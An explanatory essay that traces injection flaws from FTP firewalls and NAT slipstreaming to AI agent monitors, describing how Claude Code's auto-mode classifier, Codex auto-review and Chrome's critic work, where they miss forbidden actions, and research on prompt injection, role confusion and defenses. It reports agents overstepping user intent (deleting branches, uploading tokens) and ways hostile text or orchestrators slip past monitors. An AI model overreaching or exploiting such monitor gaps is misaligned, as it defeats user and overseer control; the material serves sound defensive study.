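McDonald and Lopatic had to move the quoted text to the start of a packet. When a TCP connection opens, each side announces the largest piece of data it will accept. They limited packets on their own machine to 100 bytes, so the server had to divide longer replies. They then sent just enough dots to fill the rest of the server's first packet, followed by the 227 text, so the second packet began with `227 (172,16,0,2,128,7)`.

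The firewall treated this as a reply to PASV. The address, 172.16.0.2, was the server's own, so it passed the check, and the firewall opened port 32775 (128 × 256 + 7).

The test server was a standard installation of Solaris 2.6, on which a service with a known flaw was listening on port 32775. McDonald and Lopatic used the flaw to replace the FTP server program with a command shell, and their next connection to port 21 gave them full control of the machine. Version 4 of FireWall-1 allowed data to flow in only one direction on the connections it opened, and it refused to open connections to ports on a list of well-known services. Neither restriction stopped the attack, because it needed no reply and port 32775 was not on the list. Version 3 had neither restriction, and McDonald and Lopatic wrote that its users should consider their FTP servers to have no TCP filtering at all. Cardon (2000),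 in *Addendum to Firewall-1 FTP Server Vulnerability*, added that the list depended on a setting, and that published answers for administrators explained how to relax it so that only ports below 1024 were blocked.

Accounts differ on whether anyone had used the method in a real attack. In an announcement that Troen (2000) forwarded to Bugtraq, Check Point called the attack a laboratory result and said it knew of no use against production systems. Mikael Olsson, a Swedish firewall developer, had described the general idea on another mailing list the day before McDonald and Lopatic published. In *Multiple firewalls*, Olsson (2000) reported that several people had responded that they had experienced similar attacks.

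The attack depended on two faults in different machines. An uncompromised server repeated the client's hostile text in its replies, and the firewall treated that text as if it had originated with the server. Checking the packet's source address could not reveal this, because the server really had sent the packet.

The firewall parsed each packet separately, while the endpoints read a continuous stream. TCP delivers bytes in order but does not guarantee how they will be divided into packets. An FTP client joins the pieces and looks for the ends of lines, so it would have read one long error message. The first packet contained the code and quotation mark that identified the text as a quotation, and the second contained the text itself. Because the firewall started afresh with each packet, it discarded the evidence that the words were not the server's.

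### Patches and further attacks

Check Point's patch made the firewall block any packet on the control connection that did not end with a newline character, such as the first half of a divided error message. The company warned that the patch could also block legitimate replies too long for one packet. Nordstrom (2000) gave the example of the welcome messages that many servers send at login.

Nordstrom proposed stricter conditions. The 227 reply would have to be the only line in its packet, end with a newline, have a plausible length and come directly after another newline. Olsson (2000) answered that an attacker could meet the conditions one by one, for instance by choosing the packet size or by using STAT, an FTP command that can return a file listing over the control connection. In a multi-line reply, RFC 959 requires the server to put something, such as a space, before any line that begins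 with a three-digit number, so that it isn't mistaken for a new reply. But wu-ftpd omitted the space, as Nordstrom had found, so an attacker could upload a file with a 227 reply in its name and ask for a listing. Der Mouse considered the whole approach hopeless because, in his view, anything that depends on where TCP divides its data is broken.

*Extending the FTP "ALG" vulnerability to any FTP client* (Olsson, March 2000) turned the method against clients by making the victim's browser repeat the hostile text. The attacker sends an email or sets up a web page with an image whose address is a long FTP link ending in the text of a PORT command. The browser requests the image and sends the whole link as a file name. If the link is padded to the right length, the PORT text begins a new packet, and the firewall opens a port on the victim's computer.

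Check Point's newline rule would have stopped the simplest form of this attack. Olsson then put an encoded line break into the link. The browser Netscape 4.7 decoded it and sent a real line break, so the control connection carried a file request followed by a complete PORT command on its own line. Even a firewall that read the stream correctly would have found a valid command. Olsson considered this a browser bug and had heard that Microsoft's browser removed the line break. The earlier remedy had been to disable passive FTP, and the remedy for the new attack was to disable active FTP, so Olsson advised disabling FTP altogether.

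*Multiple firewalls ruleset bypass through FTP. Again* (Olsson, 2002) described a third version of the attack in October 2002. It used TCP's acknowledgements, by which a receiver confirms the bytes it has received. The attacker asks the server for a file whose name looks like a 227 reply, and the server answers `5xx No such file: ` followed by the name. The attacker then confirms only the first 18 bytes, the part before the name. After a while the server resends the rest in a packet that begins with "227" and properly ends with a newline. Some firewalls that had passed the tests of 2000 could in theory be vulnerable to this version.

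CERT/CC's *Multiple vendors' firewalls do not adequately keep state of FTP traffic* (2002), a notice on this attack, lists 30 vendors, three of which had affected products. Several vendors explained why their products were safe. IBM's firewall accepted a 227 reply only if it had just seen the client send PASV. Clavister, Olsson's employer, had concluded in 2000 that no firewall could analyze such protocols safely without reassembling the whole TCP stream, because one that didn't could be attacked in too many unpredictable ways. OpenBSD's packet filter did not read FTP at all. A separate program handled FTP for the clients behind the filter, and a mistake in reading a reply could not change the filter's rules.

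Reassembly fixes the parsing fault, and IBM's check ties a reply to a request. Neither stops the applet, because it sends a real command in a well-formed stream. To stop it, the firewall would have to restrict the values it accepts in the command.

### Netfilter's list of values that a sender can forge

Netfilter, the part of Linux that filters and translates network traffic, uses connection tracking helpers to read protocols such as FTP. When the FTP helper finds a PORT command, it adds an entry, called an expectation, to a separate table. The entry describes a connection likely to follow within seconds. If a matching packet arrives, Netfilter labels it as related to the control connection, and most rule sets then admit it.

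Leblond, Neira Ayuso and colleagues, in a guide to using the helpers securely, list where each part of an expectation comes from. "Fixed" means that Netfilter takes the value from its own record of the connection, which makes it no candidate for forgery. "In CMD" means that the helper copies the value from the message, so someone could forge it. These are five of the fourteen rows, with the columns that matter most:

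| Helper | Address that may connect | Destination address | Destination port |
|---|---|---|---|
| NetBIOS (finds computers by name on a local network) | Any on the local network | Fixed | Fixed |
| IRC (chat, with direct transfers between users) | Any | Fixed | In CMD |
| FTP, default setting | Fixed | In CMD | In CMD |
| FTP, `loose` option on | Any | In CMD | In CMD |
| SIP signalling (internet calls), restriction off | Any | In CMD | In CMD |

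The labels correspond closely to observed and reported values, and the list shows how hard it is to avoid reported values. Only the NetBIOS helper takes nothing from the messages it reads. All the others exist because one party picks a port at the last moment, and the firewall can get the port number only from the message. Designers can still limit the damage by constraining everything else. The IRC helper cannot determine who will connect, but it can require that the connection go to the computer that asked for it. For FTP, the two addresses in an expectation are those of the two peers, according to the guide's text, even though the list marks the destination as "In CMD". The helper apparently reads the address but doesn't accept a third machine's unless an administrator turns on `loose`. That option permits the old transfers between servers, and Netfilter leaves it off by default because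 it could open a hole into an organization's network.

Even "fixed" values can be forged in some settings. Netfilter builds its record of a connection from packet headers, and a sender can forge the source address in a header. Leblond and colleagues therefore devote much of the guide to rules that discard packets arriving from the wrong direction, such as a packet that has an internal source address but comes in from the internet.

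They also advise administrators to limit which connections a helper reads. A loaded helper used to read all traffic on its usual port, whatever the addresses. Since Linux 3.5, administrators can turn off this automatic assignment and write rules that apply the FTP helper only to connections with a particular server. Another rule can limit the expected connections to that server and to ports from 1024 up. *Conntrack helpers*, a page on the wiki for Linux's newer filtering tool, nftables, also tells administrators to assign helpers explicitly. It warns that a helper with no restriction on the destination may allow arbitrary port forwarding, much as if strangers could add rules to the firewall.

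### Leaving the address out of the message

In 1994, Bellovin suggested a way for a firewall to work without reading the server's replies. An FTP server could use only very high port numbers for data connections, and the administrator could make sure that no dangerous service listened in that range. The firewall could then admit connections to the range under a fixed rule. The client would still learn the exact port from the reply, but a forged reply would not help an attacker, because the firewall would not act on it.

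*FTP Extensions for IPv6 and NATs* (Allman, Ostermann and Metz, 1998) introduced EPSV, a replacement for PASV whose reply contains no address. The main reason was to support IPv6, the newer version of the internet protocol, rather than to improve security. PORT and PASV have room only for the four numbers of an IPv4 address, and IPv6 addresses are longer. A server replies to EPSV with something like `229 Entering Extended Passive Mode (|||6446|)`, in which the protocol and address fields must be blank. The client connects to port 6446 at the address it is already using for the control connection, so the server cannot direct it to another address, and a translator has no address to rewrite.

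A client can also send `EPSV ALL`, after which the server must reject PORT, PASV and every other command for setting up a data connection except EPSV. The command is also meant for translators on the path, which may then forward the connection's packets without searching them for addresses. A client that later needs a transfer between two servers has to start a new session.

The 229 reply to EPSV omits the address, which the receiver can observe for itself, but still reports the port, which only the sender can supply. Unless the server keeps to a fixed range of ports, a firewall in front of it has to read the reply to learn which port to open. A server that echoes a client's text could presumably echo "229" as easily as "227".

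Clients were slow to make the corresponding change for PASV. In a reversal of the bounce attack, a malicious server can put any address in a 227 reply, including one on the client's private network, and so use the client to find out which services run there. Bernstein noted that clients of untrustworthy servers needed similar precautions, and the browser Firefox got a fix in 2007. Curl, a program and library that many applications use to transfer data, changed its default in version 7.74.0, released in December 2020. Stenberg (2020) wrote in the announcement, *trusting FTP PASV responses*, that the flaw had existed since curl first supported FTP.

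By default, curl tries EPSV first and falls back to PASV if the server does not support it. It now ignores the address in the PASV reply and connects to the address it used for the control connection. Previously, users had to turn this option on. Stenberg rated the flaw as low severity and knew of no attacks using it. He expected the change to break a small fraction of cases in which a server needs the client to connect to a different address. Users who need the old behavior can restore it.

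### NAT slipstreaming

While FTP's developers were removing addresses from its messages, routers kept their gateways for other protocols, and twenty years later one of these gateways was found to have the same fault as FireWall-1. In NAT slipstreaming, an attack Kamkar (2020) published on October 31, visiting a web page causes the visitor's router to open a port. The attack relies on SIP, a protocol for internet calls. Like FTP, SIP sets up a separate connection for the content and announces that connection's address and port in a message, so routers have gateways that read such messages.

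Kamkar examined the software of a common home router, the Netgear Nighthawk R7000, and found that its gateway checked for SIP command words at the start of a packet. The attacker's page makes the browser submit a long web form to port 5060, where SIP servers listen. The form contains a SIP message with the visitor's private address and a port the attacker chooses, preceded by enough padding that the message starts a new packet. The router processes this part of the form as a call announcement and opens the port. To calculate the padding, the attacker's server first has the browser send a large test message and measures the packets that arrive.

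Browser makers had tried to prevent this kind of attack by blocking connections to certain ports, including FTP's. After Kamkar demonstrated an earlier version in 2010 using the chat protocol IRC, they blocked its port, 6667. But some browsers stored port numbers in 32 bits, so a page could ask for port 72203 (65536 + 6667), which was not on the list. TCP then kept only the lowest 16 bits, which are 6667, so again one program checked a value and another read it differently.

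Kamkar and researchers at the security company Armis published a second version of NAT slipstreaming in January 2021. It uses H.323, another protocol for calls, whose messages can forward a call to a different address. The original attack opened ports only on the visitor's computer, but this one can reach any device on the internal network. Armis' *NAT Slipstreaming v2.0* lists firewalls from Fortinet, Cisco and HPE as affected. Owners can protect themselves by switching off the gateways, but Kamkar told the security news site The Daily Swig, in *Port-based protection gets pwned*, that internet phones then stop working.

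## AI monitors that act on what they read

Like an FTP gateway, a monitor for AI agents makes decisions by reading text, and the agent it supervises may have written some of that text. One of the best-documented monitors is part of Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic. Claude Code edits files and runs shell commands on a developer's computer.

Claude Code originally asked the user before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, reports that users accepted 93% of these requests and tended to stop reading them closely. Users could avoid the requests with a sandbox, which isolates the agent's tools but takes work to configure. They could also turn off every check. In auto mode, a second model, the classifier, makes the decisions.

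Anthropic keeps a log of its own agents' misbehavior, which includes deleting branches from a remote code repository after misreading an instruction, uploading an engineer's access token to a computing cluster, and trying to alter a production database. In each case the agent was trying to help but went further than the user intended. Anthropic tuned the classifier to catch such overreach and honest mistakes, though blocking an action also works against an agent hijacked by hostile text.

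### From the allow rules to the probe

Auto mode first checks a proposed action against allow rules. It lets through tools that cannot change anything, such as file searches, and anything the user has chosen to always allow. It suspends any user rule broad enough to permit arbitrary code, such as one allowing every command that begins with `python`, because the most dangerous commands would otherwise never reach the classifier. Edits to files inside the project also go ahead without review, since users can inspect them later through version control.

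The classifier handles the remaining actions, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere on the computer. Its first stage is a fast filter that answers yes or no in a single token, without reasoning. This stage is instructed to err on the side of blocking. An action runs if the filter does not flag it; otherwise, a second stage reads the same input and reasons in writing before it decides.

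Both stages follow a fixed template. The classifier checks the action against more than twenty rules about what to block, then against a short list of exceptions, and then considers whether the user authorized it. The template requires the classifier to judge an action by its real effect. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, for instance, the classifier has to evaluate the script's content.

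When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer way. In the March version, three blocks in a row or twenty in a session stopped the agent and brought in the user.

A separate probe scans what each tool returns, such as a web page or the contents of a file, for text meant to take control of the agent. If it finds any, it adds a warning to the result before the agent reads it.

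### Why the classifier reads so little

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Auto mode removes all tool outputs and the agent's prose, including the description that accompanies a tool call.

Anthropic removed the agent's prose so that the agent could not persuade the classifier to allow an action, for example by writing that the user had implicitly approved it earlier. The classifier should "judge what the agent did, not what the agent said". This is close to the requirement that the signal should not change when the agent describes the same action in different words.

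Tool outputs are mostly not the agent's words, and they are the main way hostile text enters the conversation. Suppose a file contains an instruction to send the project's passwords to a certain web address "for validation", and the agent obeys. The classifier never reads the file and only has to detect that the agent is sending passwords to an outside address without the user having asked for it. Because it receives no tool outputs, it cannot mistake an attacker's words in them for someone else's, which is the error FireWall-1 made with a server's replies.

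The classifier performed worse on a set of real overreaching actions when Anthropic also gave it the agent's prose and the tool outputs. Anthropic suspects that a shorter transcript is easier to read and leaves less room for the agent's framing. A classifier that received only tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly requested. Anthropic gives no figures for these comparisons, and because it added the prose and outputs together, it is unclear which of them worsened performance.

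It does give figures for the chosen design:

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real calls) | Overreaching actions missed (52 real cases) | Attempts to send data out missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage can only release actions that the first has flagged, so it reduces false alarms and adds misses. On the 10,000 calls, all by Anthropic employees, it cut mistaken blocks from about 850 to about 40. The 17% is nine of the 52 real cases, a sample so small that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

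### Permission that does not cover the action

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to the action. In one case, it took "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or set of proposed code changes) as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the history of a shared branch. In others, it treated approval of one action as approval of a similar one. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no version that was a net improvement. Under the stricter standard in Anthropic's current documentation, *permission modes*, users have to name the specific danger, such as the branch they want overwritten, and their approval normally covers only one action.

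Removing the agent's prose could not have prevented these errors, because the words that misled the classifier came from the user. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), who are outside Anthropic, tested how often such errors occur on 128 tasks in which the user's goal was clear but the permitted targets were not. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorized, partly because edits to project files, which made up 36.8% of all actions that changed anything, never reached the classifier. Among the actions that did reach it, the classifier missed 70.3% of those it should have blocked. Ji and colleagues do not think their result contradicts Anthropic's 17%, because they chose their tasks to be ambiguous.

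*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used the same tasks to examine why monitors fail. In one task, a user asks the agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose. The agent proposes to delete a colleague's files, and the monitor approves. The three coding agents in the study made 143 proposals that the benchmark's answers ruled out, and 132 of these broke rules that appeared in neither the user's request nor any earlier tool output.

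The researchers then added a sentence to each request naming the permitted owner, environment and, in most cases, software component, and submitted the same actions again. The share of forbidden actions that Claude Code's monitor missed fell from 67% to 8%, and its share of wrongly blocked actions fell from 42% to 2%. When the agents themselves started over with the clearer requests, none proposed a forbidden action in 384 runs. The added sentences came from the benchmark's answers, so they were complete and correct, which a user's own instructions may not be.

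### Values whose origin the classifier cannot see

Without tool outputs, the classifier also cannot check where the agent got a value. Suppose a user says "cancel my job", and the agent lists the jobs on a computing cluster, picks one and issues a command to cancel job abc123. The classifier receives the identifier but not the list, so it cannot determine whether the identifier came from the list or the agent made it up, or whether the job belongs to the user. Anthropic accepts this limitation in return for protection against hostile text.

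Yang and colleagues had nine models judge the same recorded actions with and without tool outputs. Without the outputs, the models missed 55% of forbidden job cancellations when given the original requests and 60% when the request stated the rule. A rule such as "only jobs owned by Alex" doesn't help a monitor that can read only a job number. When the models could also read the tool outputs, which included the owners, they missed 4%.

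Auto mode refuses to act on some unknown values. According to Anthropic, the classifier blocks a forced deletion of a whole directory if the command gives the directory as a variable whose value does not appear in the part of the conversation the classifier sees. The agent can rerun the command with the actual path written out. The classifier also trusts only the remote repositories the project had when the session began. If the agent creates a nickname such as `mirror` during the session, or points an existing one to a new address, the classifier treats the destination as external.

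### Work handed to subagents

Claude Code can divide a job among subagents, each with its own conversation. An orchestrator agent writes their instructions, which appear in each subagent's conversation where the user's message would normally be. A classifier that reads only that conversation treats the orchestrator's instructions as the user's, so any task that originated with the orchestrator looks fully authorized.

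Instructions in the user's input carry a great deal of authority. In a test in *Ajar* (2026), a study of how much various defenses allow agents to do, auto mode allowed every call presented to it when the user's input contained the instruction to make the call. That is mostly reasonable when a person wrote the instruction, since people can authorize actions on their own systems. When an orchestrator wrote it, this resembles the bounce attack, in which a client used a server's network address and the trust that came with it. Even if the orchestrator has only misunderstood the job, the subagent receives its mistaken instruction as a user's order.

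Auto mode checks the task before the subagent starts, while the classifier can still compare it with what the user asked for. If the task goes beyond that request, the classifier can refuse the handoff. Once the subagent starts, the classifier reviews each of its actions as usual.

When the subagent finishes, the classifier also reviews everything it did, because a subagent with a harmless task may have read hostile text along the way. If the classifier finds a problem, auto mode still delivers the subagent's report, but with a warning at the top. By then the subagent's actions have taken effect, so the warning can only help the orchestrator decide how far to trust the report. Anthropic has since extended review to the messages that agents send each other while they work.

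### The August 2026 results and facts about the environment

Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code for individual and team subscribers in August 2026. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) compares auto mode's classifier with people who approve commands by hand. A research firm had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of them (89%). The testers became less careful over a session, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands shown early and about 5% of those shown after fifty or more requests.

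The testers were not working on their own projects, so a mistake would have done them little harm. But records of ordinary use also suggest that people pay little attention to permission requests. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its permission requests. The classifier's 89% applies to commands whose danger was obvious, so it is weak evidence of how the classifier would handle vague requests like those that Ji and colleagues used.

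Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode, and those who approve actions by hand may do different work.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment, including whether a repository is public and whether it contains unsaved work. The share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo had shared some of these attacks with Anthropic, but the classifier also improved on a set that Anthropic had never seen, catching about half of the attacks it had previously missed and missing about 2% of those it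 had previously caught.

Claude Code's auto mode checks facts about the repository directly. Before the agent pushes code, auto mode checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted, so the classifier doesn't have to rely on a comment such as `# internal backup`. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code runs `git status` itself and passes the result to the classifier. A repository's settings can tell git to leave new files out of that report, but Anthropic notes that Claude Code includes them regardless, so a settings file can't hide them from the classifier.

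Anthropic also gave the classifier new rules about which data may go where, but does not report how much of the improvement came from these rules and how much from the observations. The rules can depend on the observations, since a rule against publishing private code is hard to apply without knowing whether the destination is public. When auto mode cannot tell whether it is public, the classifier does not block the push for that reason alone but judges its content by the other rules.

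### The tool call is also the agent's text

Even without the agent's prose, the classifier still relies on text the agent wrote, because the agent writes every tool call. The text of a shell command may not reveal what the command will do.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of an agent that proposes `make clean && make`. This common command normally deletes the old build and rebuilds the program, but a project file called the Makefile determines what it deletes. In one project the command deletes only the old build, and in another it deletes the source code and its entire history. The user's request and the agent's command are the same in both projects, so a monitor that reads only these cannot tell them apart.

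The Caper system determines a command's effects by running it. Caper first saves a copy of the agent's isolated environment. It then runs the command in that environment without network access and records which files the command changes, which protected files it reads and which connections it attempts. A separate model reads a short report of these effects and compares them with the user's task. If the model approves, the changes stay and the agent receives the output. Otherwise, Caper restores the saved copy and tells the agent why.

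To test Caper, Wu and colleagues built 102 tasks in which a program that the user asks the agent to run secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each task has a harmless twin with the same request and the same command. The same model judged the commands with different information:

| What the model reads | Tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation, including the command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
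| The same, plus effects predicted by a model | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Predicted effects prevented slightly more harm than observed ones, but the model that relied on them still blocked most of the harmless twins. It had reason to suspect a program it could not see running, but no way to confirm that it was harmless. Showing the model more of the conversation helped less than showing it observed effects. Without any report of effects, seeing the full conversation instead of the command alone reduced harm from 44.1% to 17.6% but raised the share of blocked twins from 52.0% to 61.8%. Given only the command and its observed effects, the model reduced harm to 1.0% and blocked no twins. In these tasks, the user had not asked for anything that included the hidden damage. Where a user might want the files deleted, a monitor would also have to read the request.

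Wu and colleagues also replaced auto mode's classifier in Claude Code with Caper. Harm fell from 62.7% to 6.9% on the tasks with hidden damage and from 14.8% to 10.0% on a broader set of 682 tasks. They ran both systems on the same OpenAI model for a fair comparison, so the figures compare the two designs and do not measure how well Anthropic's own classifier performs.

Observing effects helps less if the agent itself judges them. Another system in the study, YoloFS, shows the agent which files changed after each command and lets it undo the changes. With YoloFS, 35.3% of the tasks with hidden damage still ended in harm, more than four times Caper's rate.

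Caper can restore files in its own environment but cannot recall a message sent outside it, so it must cut the network connection during the trial run. This makes Caper harder to use for commands that need a remote service. Wu and colleagues did not test Caper against anyone trying to deceive it.

### Monitors in Codex and Chrome

OpenAI made different choices for Codex, its coding agent. Codex works in a sandbox, and its monitor, a second Codex agent, runs only when the first agent asks to do something the sandbox forbids. According to *Auto-review*, OpenAI's documentation for the system, the monitor reads the user's messages, the updates that the first agent has shown the user, and the relevant tool calls and their outputs. It does not receive the first agent's hidden reasoning. It can also look things up with read-only commands, though it rarely does.

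*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions at OpenAI. The sandbox permits 9,280 of them, and the monitor reviews the other 720 and refuses seven. On synthetic tests, the monitor caught 90.3% of overreaching actions and 99.3% of those caused by hostile text. Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers misled the monitor into approving commands, and that it is not a defense against a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

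Google's browser Chrome has a monitor that reads even less than Anthropic's. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a "User Alignment Critic", a separate model that checks whether each step the browsing agent proposes serves the user's goal, and vetoes it if not. The critic receives only metadata about the step, not unfiltered web content, so text on a web page cannot reach it directly. A fixed rule, rather than the critic, limits the web addresses the agent composes to ones already known to be public, because an address could carry private information to whoever runs the site.

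| What the monitor reads | Claude Code | Codex | Chrome |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's request | Yes | Yes | The stated goal |
| The agent's prose | No | Updates shown to the user | No |
| The proposed action | Yes | Yes | Metadata only |
| Tool outputs or web pages | No | Yes | Nothing unfiltered |

The available comparisons do not show which choice is best. In the study by Yang and colleagues, Codex's monitor approved 93% of forbidden actions and blocked 10% of permitted ones, while Claude Code's approved 54% and blocked 37%. The two monitors judged different agents' actions and ran on different models. Trajectory Labs, a testing company that Anthropic commissioned, tried to hijack both agents with hostile text. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against Codex with Auto-review. With the monitors switched off, 0.09% succeeded against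 Claude models and 19.03% against Codex, so most of the difference came from the agents themselves.

The experiment in which nine models judged the same actions is better evidence about tool outputs. When the user's request did not say what was permitted, the models missed 58% of forbidden actions without tool outputs and 62% with them. When the request did say, tool outputs reduced misses from 9% to 2%. A monitor can use a fact such as a job's owner only if it also knows which owners are allowed. None of the outputs contained hostile text, so the experiment measured the benefit of reading them but not the risk that led Anthropic to remove them.

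## Instructions and approvals that reach the agent as text

A monitor can work without tool outputs, but the agent usually needs them because its task depends on what the files and web pages contain. The harness adds that content to the model's input. Software splits the input into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the model processes them as a single sequence. FTP uses separate connections for commands and data, but a language model receives instructions from the person in charge and text from a stranger's web page through the same input.

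A marker at the start of each stretch of text in the sequence assigns it a role, such as system instructions, the user's turn, the model's reasoning, its answer or a tool's output. The software around the model inserts these markers, and outsiders normally cannot. But nothing inside the model enforces the roles, because the markers are only tokens that affect what the model writes next. The model learned in training to act on text in the user's role and to treat text in the tool role as information.

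### The telephone tone

In 2024, the security writer Bruce Schneier compared this weakness to one in the American telephone network. Schneier on Security's *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* describes how callers in the 1960s got free calls by playing a 2,600 Hz tone into a pay phone. The network used that tone as a control signal that only the operator's equipment was supposed to produce, but a toy whistle from a cereal box could produce it too. As long as control signals and voices shared a path, callers could send control signals, even if AT&T changed its tones or tried to keep them secret. In the 1980s, a new standard called Signaling System 7 ended the problem by moving the signals to a separate channel.

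Schneier finds the same mixture of data and commands behind many attacks on computers. One of them is prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions contained in text it is supposed to process. For example, an email assistant might receive a message telling it to forward the user's most interesting emails to a stranger and then delete them. Developers can block each such attack once they know about it, but not the whole class.

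According to Schneier, language models can't use the telephone company's solution, because people want a model's behavior to depend on its data. Suppose a user tells an agent to install a program by following the steps in its README file. A stranger wrote those steps, so a channel reserved for the user's own words would exclude them, even though the user wants the agent to follow them.

Prepared statements solved a similar problem in databases. A program first sends the database a command with blanks in it, then supplies the values separately, so a value cannot become part of the command. When CERT.at, Austria's computer emergency team, published *Don't say "Jehova" to an LLM* (2025), it had found no equivalent for language models, where commands and data are both plain English. People can confuse the two as well. CERT.at recounts how a chief executive forwarded a phishing email to a secretary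 with a vague request to handle it. The executive wanted the secretary to check whether the email was genuine, but the secretary understood the request as an order to do what the email demanded.

Schneier's argument applies to current designs and does not rule out better ones. He predicts that a researcher will someday find a way to separate the control and data paths.

### How models tell roles apart

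If models reliably followed the role markers, a single sequence might be safe enough. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell tested whether models do this in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026). They put identical passages of ordinary web text inside the markers for each of five roles, then trained a probe to identify the role from the numbers the model computes for each token. Because the passages were the same for every role, the probe could learn only the effect of the markers.

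They first applied the probe to a conversation about gardening, using gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model. With the correct markers in place, the probe gave the model's reasoning an average 85% probability of being reasoning. The figure was 83% when the researchers removed all the markers and 85% when they put the entire conversation inside user markers. In the latter case, the probe gave the same text only a 2% probability of coming from the user. Text that sounded like reasoning had the same internal effect as text marked as reasoning, even when the markers attributed it to the user.

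The result held across four models and 200 real conversations. When Ye and colleagues put users' messages inside tool markers, the probes still gave those messages a 76% to 88% probability of being user text and at most a 20% probability of being tool output.

A statement about who wrote a text also affects how a model represents it. The researchers hid a command to upload a private file in web pages and wrapped it in 212 different framings, some of which stated that the text came from the user. The framings with that statement made up 24% of the set but all of the top 5% when ranked by how strongly the probe classified the command as user text. In 1,000 trials, agents obeyed the command 2% of the time in the group where the probe's score was lowest and 70% of the time where it was highest. A web page containing the sentence "the user has approved this" might therefore gain some of the authority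 of a real approval.

Genuine instructions can also lose authority. The probes showed text as less like a system instruction the later it came in the sequence, and adding real system markers made no difference. If an operator sends an agent a new rule late in a long session, it may carry less weight than the same rule sent at the start.

*MIT Technology Review* reported on the research in July 2026, and Slashdot excerpted the article in *A Fundamental Flaw Leaves LLMs Strikingly Vulnerable To Attack*. In the excerpt, Ye says there is a "real probability" that the problem is "fundamentally unsolvable". Jasmine Cui expects a "huge economic incentive" for such attacks. The researchers had since seen similar results with models from Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek. The paper is more cautious. Its probes covered four models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, and it lists how to design models with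 cleanly separated roles as an open question. The measurements are good evidence that these models lack a dependable boundary between roles, but they do not show that such a boundary is impossible.

### Training models to rank instructions

OpenAI trains its models to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which system instructions outrank those of the developer, then come the user's, and then any in tool outputs. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define it formally. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses, and let Cᵢ be the responses that satisfy the instructions of the i-th role, counting from the top. Then

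Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if that intersection is not empty, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

Suppose the system instructions forbid the model to reveal a PIN. If the user asks for an answer in French, the model can follow both instructions and should do so. If the user asks for the PIN, the instructions conflict, and the model should ignore the user's request. This rule works only if the model assigns each instruction to the correct role, and Ye and colleagues found that models do this unreliably.

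Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini on simple tasks that a short program could grade. An attacking model wrote a conflicting message for a lower-ranking role, tried it on the model in training, and revised it. Average robustness on 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. The researchers also paid 127 people to attack the model, with bounties for success. The attackers broke the original model on 36.2% of their tasks and the trained one on 11.7%, or 7.1% when a second copy of the model checked the answers.

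The human testers used the same kinds of tasks as the training, so their results may overstate how well the method works. On CyberSecEval 2, an outside benchmark that includes prompt injection, the score rose only from 88% to 91%. When the researchers trained an attacking model against the finished one, the attacker's success rate kept rising. The training barely reduced performance in science and mathematics, but the model's win rate against o1, an older OpenAI model, fell from 71% to 66%, and a measure of users' preferences fell from 0.46 to 0.40.

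Ye and colleagues argue that current defenses teach models to recognize familiar attacks rather than to perceive roles. GPT-5-Mini improved on kinds of tasks absent from its training, which suggests that it learned something more general than a list of attacks. Still, a model that fails on one task in nine against a persistent person cannot be the only check on whether an approval is real.

### Marking data before the model reads it

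A model first replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers from a fixed table. Normally the word "delete" gets the same vector in a user's request as in a web page. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) changes this step for tokens that belong to the data. It splits each of their vectors into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair a quarter turn, so that (x, y) becomes (−y, x). The rotation adds no parameters, and developers can apply it to an existing model, then fine-tune the model to use it.

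In ASIDE, the software that assembles the input selects which tokens to rotate based on where they came from. The rotation gives the model extra information about each token that the author of the text cannot set. For example, the author of a web page can label its text as the user's message but cannot undo the rotation.

To measure the effect, Zverev and colleagues placed an unrelated instruction either among the model's instructions or in its data. A model scores well if it follows the instruction when it is among the instructions and ignores it when it is in the data. Across six models, ASIDE raised this score by 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points over ordinary models given the same fine-tuning. Average success rates for hidden instructions fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one set of text tasks and from 45.6% to 28.1% on a harder set. The models remained about as useful by most measures.

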